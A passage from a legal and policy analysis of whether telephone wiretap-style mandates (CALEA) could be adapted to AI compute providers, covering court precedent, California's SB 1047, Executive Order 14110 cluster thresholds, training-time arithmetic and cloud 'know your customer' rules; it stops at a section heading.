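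The challengers feared that the word "support" could eventually be read to cover a whole campus network, since all of it in some sense helps carry traffic to the internet. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide the point. It said that the order expressly excluded private networks and that the colleges could sue if the FCC ever extended its interpretation. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, this satisfied the colleges, which did not join the petition for rehearing.

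The decision did not settle who is responsible at the point of connection. If a university buys its internet link from a commercial provider, the duty naturally falls on the provider. If the university owns the equipment that makes the connection, the footnote could be read as placing the duty on the university, at least for that equipment. The order is also confusing because, as Bradner (2005) pointed out in a column soon after it appeared, the FCC left open whether to exempt providers of educational and research networks just after concluding that some of these networks were private and already exempt.

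### After *Chevron*

The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now interpret statutes using their own judgement, and may not accept an agency's reading simply because the statute is ambiguous. The Court also recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion by statute, for instance by expressly authorising it to define a term. A court then decides the limits of that delegation and checks that the agency has reasoned properly within them. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents.

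The replacement clause holds up fairly well under this approach. It applies where the FCC "finds" that a service is a replacement and that coverage is in the public interest, and the 2006 majority had already called this an express delegation. A court would probably still respect the FCC's judgement about whether a particular service does what a telephone does and whether covering it is in the public interest. It is less clear who decides what "substantial portion" means. A court could treat the phrase as a limit on the FCC's power and interpret it independently, which would reopen the argument about counting customers. None of the three arguments that the D.C. Circuit addressed in 2006 challenged the functional reading, so the ruling supports it only indirectly.

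The information-services exclusion is more vulnerable. Its wording does not direct the FCC to find or define anything, and the majority upheld the FCC's interpretation as reasonable without saying that it was the best one. A court considering the question afresh would have to choose between the FCC's reading and Judge Edwards's. The 2006 precedent probably protects the FCC's coverage of broadband and interconnected telephony, but it would protect a new use of the clause much less, especially for a service that combined transmission with a good deal of computing.

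## Rewriting the carrier test for compute

The FCC could not bring a company that rents out AI chips under CALEA by the route it used for broadband in 2005. CALEA excludes information services, which the U.S. Code's *Interception of Digital and Other Communications* defines to include offering a capability for "storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications". That fairly describes renting out a cluster, the activity that a compute mandate would target. The developer uploads its code and data over a network, the chips process the data into a model, the operator's disks store copies of the model along the way, and the developer retrieves the result.

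CALEA excludes a company only "insofar as" it provides information services, so the FCC could try to split a compute provider's service into parts, as it did with broadband. The computing would still be excluded, because in 2005 the FCC described what CALEA leaves out as the "computing capabilities" that a company adds to transmission. CALEA would cover only the link that carries the developer's data to and from the data centre. A wiretap there would capture files going in and out but not the training, which takes place between the chips.

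Those chips constantly exchange data through network switches, and an agency might call that switching. It would still have to find that the cluster's network replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service. The FCC judged replacement by what the telephone exchange did in 1994, which was to carry local calls and give people access to other services such as the internet. A network that links processors inside a data hall does not perform either function.

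Judge Edwards's point about e-mail storage in the 2006 case suggests another argument, that computing, considered apart from its transmission, might not be offered "via telecommunications" either and so might fall outside the exclusion. But a company outside the exclusion is still not a carrier unless it transmits or switches communications. Edwards also quoted a Supreme Court warning that Congress does not delegate decisions of great economic significance "in so cryptic a fashion". The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the FCC anyway, but that case involved broadband companies, which carry communications. Congress would need to write a new law to cover compute.

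### The covered function

CALEA ties its duty to transmission and switching because a carrier handles the customer's message at those points. For compute, the nearest equivalent is administrative control of the machines, which Oracle appears to have at Abilene.

Congress could instead define providers by what their customers do, for example by covering anyone whose machines train AI models. A tax and disclosure bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 shows a problem with this approach. As the law firm King & Spalding explained in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill's tax provisions would count a facility as an AI data centre if at least 20 per cent of it "is used for developing or operating artificial intelligence", but do not specify how to calculate the share. The share could be measured by floor space, electricity or hours of use, and could change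 from month to month. A definition based on what the machines can do would avoid this problem.

The new law would also need a narrower exclusion than the one for information services. Heim and colleagues draw a workable line, including services that give customers enough freedom to decide what the hardware does and excluding those that offer only a ready-made model. A chatbot user's question runs on many chips, but the user cannot use those chips to train anything. Heim and colleagues also include some platforms where the provider manages part of the software, if the customer still decides how to use the hardware.

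CALEA's words "common carrier for hire" would have to go as well if Congress wanted to reach developers that supply their own compute.

### What would a newcomer replace?

The replacement clause depends on an established service that new ones can replace. In 1994 that was the local telephone exchange, and the FCC could list its functions. Frontier training has no comparable established service. In 2024 Heim and colleagues observed that the most advanced AI research took place at or with hyperscalers, while some AI companies managed their own data centres. By 2026 OpenAI was also renting from CoreWeave, a newer type of chip-rental company known as a neocloud.

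One possible baseline is renting a large cluster. The FCC's functional reading looks at what a service does for one customer. Under that reading, a company that rents out eight chips at a time replaces a significant part of a large rental, because its customers also get AI chips, storage and software. The test would therefore cover thousands of small rentals that have nothing to do with frontier training. Congress could avoid this by covering only newcomers that rent out whole large clusters, but then a service that pooled many owners' chips might not be covered even if it could host the same training run. A developer that stopped renting and built its own cluster would probably not be covered either, because it would not be providing a rental service.

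The other possible baseline is the ability to complete a frontier training run. This is closer to what the government cares about, and it applies equally to rented, owned and pooled chips. But "frontier" is hard to define in advance. Another of Warner's bills, which would give the National Security Agency access to new frontier models before release, covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on dangerous tasks. A capability test could work there because the model already exists when the duty begins. A compute provider must install its monitoring before the run starts, so the definition of a covered provider needs a measurable quantity of computing.

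The definition also needs a time limit, because a small cluster can complete almost any run given enough time. At the speeds Epoch AI gives for Abilene, a thousand H100-class chips running at peak speed would need about eight years to match Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Nobody would train a frontier model that way, but without a time limit the thousand chips would qualify.

The two services differ most in how they depend on scale. A telephone company with a hundred customers gives each of them the same ability to make and receive calls as a company with a million does, so the FCC could reasonably ignore the number of customers when it judged replacement. Frontier training, however, is possible only at scale, and the customers of a company that rents out eight chips can't do any of it. The test for compute therefore has to include the provider's size.

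Congress could leave size out of the test and let an agency consider it as part of the public interest, as the FCC may do with small carriers. That would be more flexible and would stop companies from staying just under a fixed line. But every small cloud company would have to guess whether the agency would eventually cover it. CALEA's lack of a minimum size is tolerable partly because even the smallest telephone company may carry a suspect's calls, whereas a company with eight chips cannot host the run that the government is looking for.

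One weakness of this argument for a size element is that a developer might divide one training run among several providers that are each too small to count. This is difficult now because the chips must be closely networked. If training across distant machines became practical, compute would become more like telephone service, where even a small supplier can carry part of the activity that matters. A test based on cluster size would then miss that activity.

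### The public-interest finding

Competition, one of the factors the FCC weighed under CALEA, needs a different analysis for compute. The FCC could treat broadband companies alike, but a size element would cover large compute providers and exempt their smaller rivals. Heim and colleagues noted that American and British competition authorities were already examining the ties between AI companies and the concentrated market for large-scale compute. They expected their proposal to have little effect on competition because it would apply only to very large providers and customers, which is plausible but not yet established.

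An agency should also consider whether a company can carry out the duty, which was one reason the FCC left out pay telephone operators, and whether another covered company already keeps the same records. It should consider customer privacy too.

The Commerce Department is the obvious candidate to make the finding. In January 2024 it proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of that proposal. Whichever agency Congress chooses, the statute should expressly authorise it to define the key terms, since courts no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous.

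The following clause is an illustration of how these pieces could fit together. It does not come from any bill.

> (1) A covered compute provider is any person or public body that has administrative control of a computing cluster, to the extent it lets anyone, including itself, run software of the user's choosing on the cluster. (2) A computing cluster is a set of machines networked closely enough to work on one training run and able to perform [amount] of computation within [period]. The Secretary shall set both figures by rule. (3) The Secretary may by rule extend clause (1) to a person who supplies computing power in another way, to the extent the Secretary finds that the service enables a user to complete a training run of that amount within that period, and that coverage is in the public interest. (4) In judging the public interest, the Secretary shall consider whether the person can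 carry out the duty, whether another covered provider already does so for the same run, and the effects on competition, new technology, privacy and national security. (5) A person is not a covered compute provider to the extent it offers only the use of a finished model.

Paragraph (1) would cover Oracle at Abilene and leave out Crusoe, which runs the building. Coverage would be less clear if Oracle handed over the bare machines and let OpenAI manage them, because both companies might then have administrative control. Congress could accept the overlap, since the FCC also covered two companies on the same internet call, or it could let one company fulfill the duty for both.

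### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed a compute mandate. Both houses passed it in late August, but the governor vetoed it. Most of the bill concerned developers, though section 22604 applied to any "person that operates a computing cluster", which the bill defined by speed (at least 10²⁰ operations per second) and by fast network connections between the machines. The section covered operators whether or not they served the public or charged for their service.

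The operator's duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which for a model trained from scratch initially meant more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The operator would have had to:

- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- repeat those checks each time the customer used that much compute again
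- log the internet addresses and times of the customer's access
- keep records of its compliance for seven years and give them to the state Attorney General on request
- build the ability to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Under this wording, the operator did not have to prove that a customer was training, which is technically difficult. Using enough compute triggered the checks, even if the customer used it only to answer users' questions. However, the section gave no period over which to count the compute.

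The shutdown provision closely resembles a capability mandate, since it required operators to be able to carry out a shutdown but did not specify who could order one. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction for a violation of the law. The bill required developers, but not operators, to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, although an operator might have been hosting a model that a hospital or power company relied on.

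The bill never defined "customer". In ordinary usage, a company that trains on its own machines has no customer, so section 22604 would not have covered it. Heim and colleagues give Meta as an example of a company that provides compute mainly to itself. The word is also unclear when a subsidiary operates the cluster and its parent trains on it. A court would have to decide whether the parent is a customer, and the group could try to structure itself so that the parent isn't one.

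This gap was narrower than it looks, because a separate section required every developer of a covered model, including one that supplied its own compute, to build a shutdown capability before training began. But the government would have lost the independent record, because no outside operator would have been checking the developer's account of its activities.

The bill also left out public bodies. It defined a "person" to include only nongovernmental organisations, so section 22604 would not have covered a cluster run by a government agency. This exclusion might have extended to CalCompute, the public cluster the bill proposed, if the state had operated it directly. A private operator with a government customer would still have had the section's duties. The bill's exception for federal contracts applied only to the section on developers.

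Operators would have faced modest penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. A developer whose first violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's training cost, which could exceed $10 million if the model was trained from scratch. An operator renting out a cluster for $100 million might have found it cheaper to pay the fine than to lose the customer.

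### Objections to the telephone analogy

In July 2026 Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University centre, told a Senate subcommittee that telecommunications history could guide AI regulation, though he called the two fields "imperfect analogs". He drew on the long tradition of requiring telegraph and telephone companies to treat similar customers alike (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). Samuel Morse's telegraph company adopted a first-come, first-served rule in 1846, and Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879. Ramzanali would apply the principle to companies that sell access to AI models, which he thinks can pick winners among the start-ups that build on those models. He did not propose a wiretap-style duty for compute providers.

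Common carriage is a poor fit for compute, where large customers negotiate their own contracts and some developers have close partnerships with a single supplier. Compute also has no counterpart to the single telephone network through which most people once reached everything else. These differences are a good reason not to copy CALEA's definition, but they are a weaker objection to a mandate, because legislatures have imposed similar duties on businesses that were never telephone monopolies. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and to banks, which must identify customers, keep records and act against money laundering. SB 1047's customer checks are closer to the banking rules than to CALEA, and a California Assembly analysis called them "know your customer" requirements.

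A computation is also harder to interpret than an intercepted message. A police officer who hears a telephone call can usually understand it, but an operator that sees ten thousand busy chips does not know what they are producing. Finding out could mean examining the customer's code and data. Lu argues that this could violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, particularly if the customer has encrypted its data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from the cloud operator even while the chips are processing it. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech, which the First Amendment prohibits.

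Lu thinks the government could probably require providers to report objective measures such as processing power used and run length, because customers have a weaker privacy claim to information that the provider necessarily holds. This resembles CALEA's distinction between call-identifying information and the content of a call, and CALEA already does not require carriers to break encryption they did not supply. A compute mandate limited to usage records would therefore keep the part of the analogy that works best. Lu's criticism of the Commerce Department's draft rule supports the same limit. The draft required providers to report runs partly on the basis of what the model might be capable of, without explaining how they would know, and she thinks compliance could have pushed them to examine customers' data.

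Even if it relied on usage records, a compute mandate might require routine records on every large customer, whereas CALEA prepares carriers to tap particular people under a court order or other lawful authorisation. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request an operator's compliance records without a court order. Routine record-keeping does have a precedent in the telephone industry, since some governments require communications companies to retain data on all their customers, as Heim and colleagues note. Those rules are more intrusive than a compute mandate would be, because they affect whole populations, while only a small number of companies rent enough compute to train a frontier model. A mandate could also keep the records with the provider until a court ordered their release.

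The duty to halt a run has no counterpart in CALEA. A wiretap is supposed to leave the call undisturbed so that the person under surveillance does not notice. Halting a run interrupts the customer's business immediately, and a mistaken order could be very expensive. An airline's duty to refuse boarding is a closer precedent. Congress could reasonably demand stronger evidence for an order to halt than for an order to hand over records, even if the same company had to be able to carry out both.

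The most practical objection is security, because an intruder can also use a capability built for the government. Ramzanali described how Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, breached at least eight American carriers from 2021 onwards and reached the systems they use to fulfil lawful wiretap requests. The group could locate users and intercept the calls and texts of Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris while they were candidates. A similar breach at a compute provider could expose which company was training what, or let an attacker halt a rival's training run.

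Ramzanali attributes the breach largely to stolen passwords and known flaws that the carriers had not fixed. If so, better security would have prevented much of the damage and left the wiretap systems less exposed. But the breach happened even though carriers had been subject for decades to CALEA, which has its own section on systems security. The FCC required carriers to secure their networks against intrusion in January 2025, then reversed course that November in favour of voluntary commitments. SB 1047 required cluster operators only to consider industry best practices and official guidance. A compute mandate that included a remote shutdown would need a stricter security duty than SB 1047's, in force from the day the shutdown capability was switched on.

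## Size thresholds

A mandate that covers compute providers by size needs a coverage threshold, the size at which the duty begins. Lawmakers could base the threshold on a cluster's peak speed, chip count, or power draw, on the provider's total capacity, or on the amount of computing one customer uses. The choice matters because only some of these figures are available before a training run starts.

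Peak speed is the number of operations per second a cluster would perform if every chip ran at full speed. An operator can calculate it from the chipmaker's specifications before switching the machines on, so it suits a duty to install monitoring in advance. However, the result depends on how the law counts an operation.

Chip counts are easier to check, because they can be taken from invoices or a walk through the building, but they go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's speed estimate for Abilene and Crusoe's figure of up to 50,000 chips per building imply that each chip there performs at least 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about two and a half times as fast as Nvidia's H100, the older chip that analysts use as a common unit. A leaked draft of American export rules addressed this by setting its lowest tier at fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips "or chips with equivalent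 computing capacity", according to Fudan University. The last phrase effectively turns a chip count into a speed threshold. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Electrical power is the hardest of these to hide, and governments already use it in data-centre rules, including in Britain and the EU. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a July 2025 order meant to speed up construction, defines a data centre project as one needing more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need up to 35 megawatts before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the amount of computing a provider can run below a fixed power threshold grows every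 year.

A provider's total capacity is a poor guide to whether it could host a frontier training run. A company with 100 sites of 500 H100s each would own 50,000 chips, but any one site would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Total capacity is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued for a threshold based on a customer's total operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations. At its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take 14 million chip-hours. If the chips average 30 per cent of peak, the figure is 47 million. A provider that does not measure this percentage would have to assume one, and could flag a customer far too early or too late.

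Cumulative use also builds up only as the run proceeds, so by the time a customer crosses the threshold, it is too late for the provider to start building monitoring tools. A sensible law would therefore use cluster speed to decide who must build the capability and a customer's cumulative use to decide when the provider must apply it. California's SB 1047 combined the two roughly this way. A customer could still divide its work among providers, and Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government to make that harder.

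### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report large training runs and large computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and computing power, including a developer that used it only for its own work.

The order's own definition applied until Commerce set its own conditions (Federal Register, 2023). The machines had to be in one data centre, be "transitively connected" by data-centre links faster than 100 Gbit/s, and have a combined theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

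The location condition leaves unclear whether a campus like Abilene is one data centre or eight. "Transitively connected" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a direct link between A and C. The order included a bandwidth condition because chips working on one model must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle. It did not specify whether 100 Gbit/s (100 billion bits per second) referred to each link, each machine or all the connections together.

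The speed condition is the least precise. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit, so reaching 10²⁰ takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit or 50,000 in 8-bit. Using the speeds chipmakers advertise "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip multiplications by zero, would halve the 8-bit figure to about 25,000. Chips also usually multiply and add in a single step, and counting that step as one operation instead of the customary two would raise the 16-bit figure to about 200,000. The cluster size needed to meet the threshold could therefore vary by a factor of eight.

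In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would settle part of this. It specified speed "without sparsity" and counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. It raised the bandwidth condition to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. But it did not name a number format, so the threshold could be 50,000 or 100,000 H100s, depending on the format.

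A law can fix this by naming the number format or by using a measure that accounts for it. American export controls use total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores the same in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, because it does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are twice as long.

The rule seems never to have been finalized. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not yet final that November, and President Trump revoked the executive order two months later. The bureau had relied on the Defense Production Act for its power to demand the reports, but it was using that power to carry out the order.

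### From speed to training time

A threshold on cluster speed makes sense only in relation to a run of some size, finished within some period. The formula is:

> training time = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve during the run. A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 30 per cent utilisation performs 3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days. The table applies the same utilisation to smaller clusters, with speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Its last column uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

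| H100 chips (approx.) | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10²⁰ | 39 days | 193 days |
| 25,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 77 days | 386 days |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 193 days | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 years | 26 years |
| 16 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 330 years | 1,650 years |

The executive order's thresholds for training runs and clusters did not match. A cluster with half the reportable speed, running at 30 per cent utilisation, could complete a reportable 10²⁶-operation run in eleven weeks, which is a practical schedule. The developer would have had to report the run, but the owner would not have had to report the cluster. To cover every cluster that could finish such a run in 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation, the speed threshold would have to be about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If developers could reach 50 per cent, it would have to be about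 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

A threshold of 10²⁰ works better for a run the size of Grok 4's. A cluster just under it would need more than six months to finish the run, and a cluster half as fast would need more than a year. A developer racing its competitors is unlikely to wait that long, although a government or a company trying to avoid attention might.

Any fixed threshold will serve its purpose less well over time, and lawmakers have to decide whether to raise or lower it. If the mandate is meant to follow the frontier, the threshold should rise with training compute, which grows roughly fivefold each year, so 10²⁰ would become 2.5 × 10²¹ after two years. If the aim is to oversee every model above a given level of capability, the threshold should fall, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. By one estimate, the amount needed falls by a factor of three each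 year, so 10²⁰ would become about 10¹⁹ in the same two years. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess the threshold periodically, with industry's help, to keep up with training efficiency. That would work only if the statute specified which of the two aims the agency should pursue.

### Training across several sites

The single-building condition assumed that each training run would take place in one building, which was already doubtful when the order came out. Google's technical report on Gemini, published five weeks later, described training the largest Gemini model across several data centres. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across multiple data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network joining its Fairwater site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, to train models across both sites. These are the companies' own accounts,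 but they come from three of the largest developers and suppliers.

Developers can train a model across several sites because some of the communication is less urgent than the rest. Chips that share a single copy of the model must exchange results constantly, so they stay close together. But each site can hold its own full copy, train it on different data, and then combine its changes with those of the other sites. If a model has a trillion adjustable numbers and each change takes 16 bits, each site has to send 16 trillion bits per exchange. That takes 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s but under two seconds over a fibre bundle carrying 10,000 Gbit/s. Distance adds little delay, since light travels 1,000 kilometres through fibre in about five milliseconds. Developers can also compress the changes or exchange them less often, which is how some groups train smaller models over the open internet.

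A developer could therefore use three sites of 20,000 H100s each. Every site would have a peak speed of about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, well under the executive order's threshold. Together they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 32 days at 30 per cent utilisation, if the links between them did not slow the run. If the links cut the speed by a fifth, the run would take only 40 days.

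Commerce's proposal to drop the location condition would have dealt with this, but it created another problem. Large cloud companies connect their data centres by links much faster than 300 Gbit/s. The definition includes machines connected through a chain of others, so a company's entire network might be one cluster, and the threshold would then measure the company's total capacity. The proposed rule kept the words "data center networking", which could be read to exclude links between sites, but the bureau's explanation referred only to "networking". A company with three linked sites therefore could not have been sure whether it had one cluster or three.

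Lawmakers could avoid both problems by counting sites as one cluster if the operator runs a single training job across them or lets customers do so. An inspector could check this in the operator's job-scheduling software and sales terms. An operator might add this ability later, so it would need to notify the agency before linking sites in this way.

### A threshold of sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has proposed a far lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring above 10²². Governments would have to place every cluster with more computing capacity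 than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to perform work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify even if no cable connected them. The draft also limits memory, to stop developers from training across many small sets of chips, and forbids governments from splitting clusters to get under the threshold. A domestic compute law could adopt the rule against splitting clusters whatever size threshold it set.

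Scher and colleagues base the number on the same training-time formula. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored owner could complete a small run, but a prohibited one would be impractical. The threshold depends on the treaty's ban on research into better training methods. Without that ban, they note, the cluster size that needs monitoring would shrink about threefold a year.

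They also considered how small a cluster inspectors could find. Their best guesses are that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 probably are too, and those with fewer than 100 are quite difficult. They are unsure about 1,000. A government enforcing a threshold much lower than 10,000 chips would probably need sales records and tips from insiders as well as satellite images and electricity data.

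The sixteen-chip threshold is designed for a treaty to halt AI development. It would be too low for a mandate aimed at frontier training runs, since a cluster that size would need centuries to complete one.

### How many clusters each threshold catches

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters. That estimate is now out of date, and it counted companies, each of which may own several clusters. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Abilene campus alone has about twenty times the threshold speed of 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and each of its eight buildings would exceed it separately. The campus could therefore be counted as one cluster or eight.

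Every million H100-equivalents in the world can fill at most about 20 clusters of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic (50,000 chips each), 40 clusters of 25,000 chips, or 100 clusters of 10,000. Just above the treaty's threshold of 16 chips, they could make up nearly 60,000 clusters. The real numbers would be much lower, because the largest companies concentrate their chips in a few huge sites. Even so, cutting the threshold from 50,000 chips to 10,000 would probably add tens of clusters per million chips, while cutting it to 16 could add thousands.

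### The cost of covering too many

Reporting takes little work. The bureau estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It expected the rule to burden no small businesses, which it defined as those with at most $47 million in annual revenue. That was reasonable, because 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.6 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give.

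The capability to identify runs, keep records and halt jobs on order costs more than a quarterly report, and much of the cost does not depend on the size of the cluster. If the software and staff cost $1 million, that would be less than 0.1% of the price of a 50,000-chip cluster but twice the price of a 16-chip one. If the mandate covered small providers, some would stop renting out chips, leaving more of the market to the largest providers.

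Each additional company covered also gives intruders another system to attack. Even large carriers failed to keep Salt Typhoon out of their wiretap systems, and a small cloud company with few engineers is unlikely to defend itself better. The agency's records would be another target. The bureau called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, and Scher and colleagues list leaks through verification among the drawbacks of their treaty.

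A high threshold reduces the number of these systems but does not protect the biggest ones, where a false shutdown order would do the most damage. Those need better security. The government could do without built-in access to small providers, because their billing records already show roughly how much computing each customer has used, and investigators can seek those records through ordinary legal process.

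## Hyperscalers and GPU neoclouds

Hyperscalers and neoclouds both rent out computers, so they easily meet the "for hire" part of CALEA's definition. The "common carrier" part is harder to apply because it requires an offer to the general public. Hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft will sell to almost anyone with a credit card, but a neocloud may have only a few large customers, each with a negotiated contract. A neocloud that built a single cluster for one developer could fairly say that it does not serve the public. A definition that covers both has to be based on the service provided, regardless of the number of customers.

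### What neoclouds sell, and to whom

A hyperscaler offers storage, databases and web hosting as well as AI chips, and it uses many of its machines for its own products. A neocloud mainly sells time on AI chips, usually Nvidia's.

CoreWeave, one of the largest, had 32 data centres and more than 250,000 AI chips at the end of 2024, using about 360 megawatts of power, according to the prospectus for its 2025 stock market listing. It reported about 590 megawatts in use and contracts for 2.9 gigawatts by the end of September 2025.

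The prospectus also disclosed that Microsoft supplied 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and that CoreWeave's two largest customers together supplied 77 per cent. During 2025 CoreWeave announced contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta, which made it less dependent on Microsoft. Hyperscalers are also the main tenants of other neoclouds. Nebius, a Dutch company, agreed in September 2025 to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of capacity from a site in Vineland, New Jersey.

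Neoclouds have so few customers that they can easily keep records of them. But when the customer is a hyperscaler, those records may not show which developer is using the chips.

### Executive Order 13984

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving on before investigators could get the records. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

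The White House text applies to "infrastructure as a service", which roughly means renting out basic computing. The product must give a consumer "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and let them run software "that is not predefined". The definition includes free trials, virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that each behave like a separate one) and bare-metal servers (whole physical computers rented to one customer). It applies whether or not the provider helps to configure and maintain the system.

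Most of this wording comes from Mell and Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (2011), written for the federal standards agency. It divides cloud services into infrastructure, where customers install their own operating system and programs; platforms, where they run their own programs on a system the provider manages; and software, where they use the provider's programs. The executive order adopted the infrastructure definition but loosened it. Mell and Grance wrote that the customer does not control the underlying infrastructure, while under the order the customer "typically" does not control "most" of the hardware.

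A provider is any "United States person" that offers such a product, a term that includes anyone located in the United States. The definition has no minimum size and does not require the provider to serve the public, so it covers both Amazon and CoreWeave. It probably also covers Nebius's operation in New Jersey, despite the company's Dutch headquarters. However, a hyperscaler that trains its own model on its own machines is not providing infrastructure as a service, because the product must be "offered to a consumer".

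### The 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce's January 2024 draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have required every provider to have a written programme for identifying customers. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, e-mail address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it.

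The draft also implemented part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A provider would have had to report a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. This duty would have applied if the provider knew of such a transaction or was aware of a high probability of one, and a provider could not have escaped it by deliberately avoiding the facts. The draft did not say that providers had to build tools to detect training, so it was a reporting rule and not a capability mandate, although Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict or refuse accounts linked to foreign hackers.

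The two orders relied partly on emergency powers over foreign threats, so American customers were largely exempt. CoreWeave would have been a covered provider, but it would not have had to report a training run by OpenAI.

Commerce interpreted the definition much more broadly than its wording suggests. The draft said the definition included every service in which the customer contracts for access to hardware that someone else controls. Commerce gave the examples of content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers, and domain name resolution, which looks up a website's numerical address. Customers of most such services don't install any software, so the examples are hard to reconcile with the words "not predefined".

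The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition could cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini read the same draft as covering a comparatively narrow group, made up of the well-known hyperscalers, certain data centre operators and some core internet services. The i2Coalition had an interest in emphasising the burden, but the disagreement shows that companies could not easily tell whether the rule applied to them. A compute mandate could avoid much of this uncertainty by covering only services that let customers choose which software to run.

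The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalised the draft rule that the AGORA database lists as the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. AGORA still recorded it as a proposal in 2026. The end of Biden's AI order removed the basis for the rule's training reports, but its identity checks rest on an order Trump issued in 2021.

The government has since regulated some rented computing through export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reported that a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. The rule has no general requirement to identify customers, so it does not replace the 2024 draft. According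 to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules at all.

### Testing the definition on what companies sell

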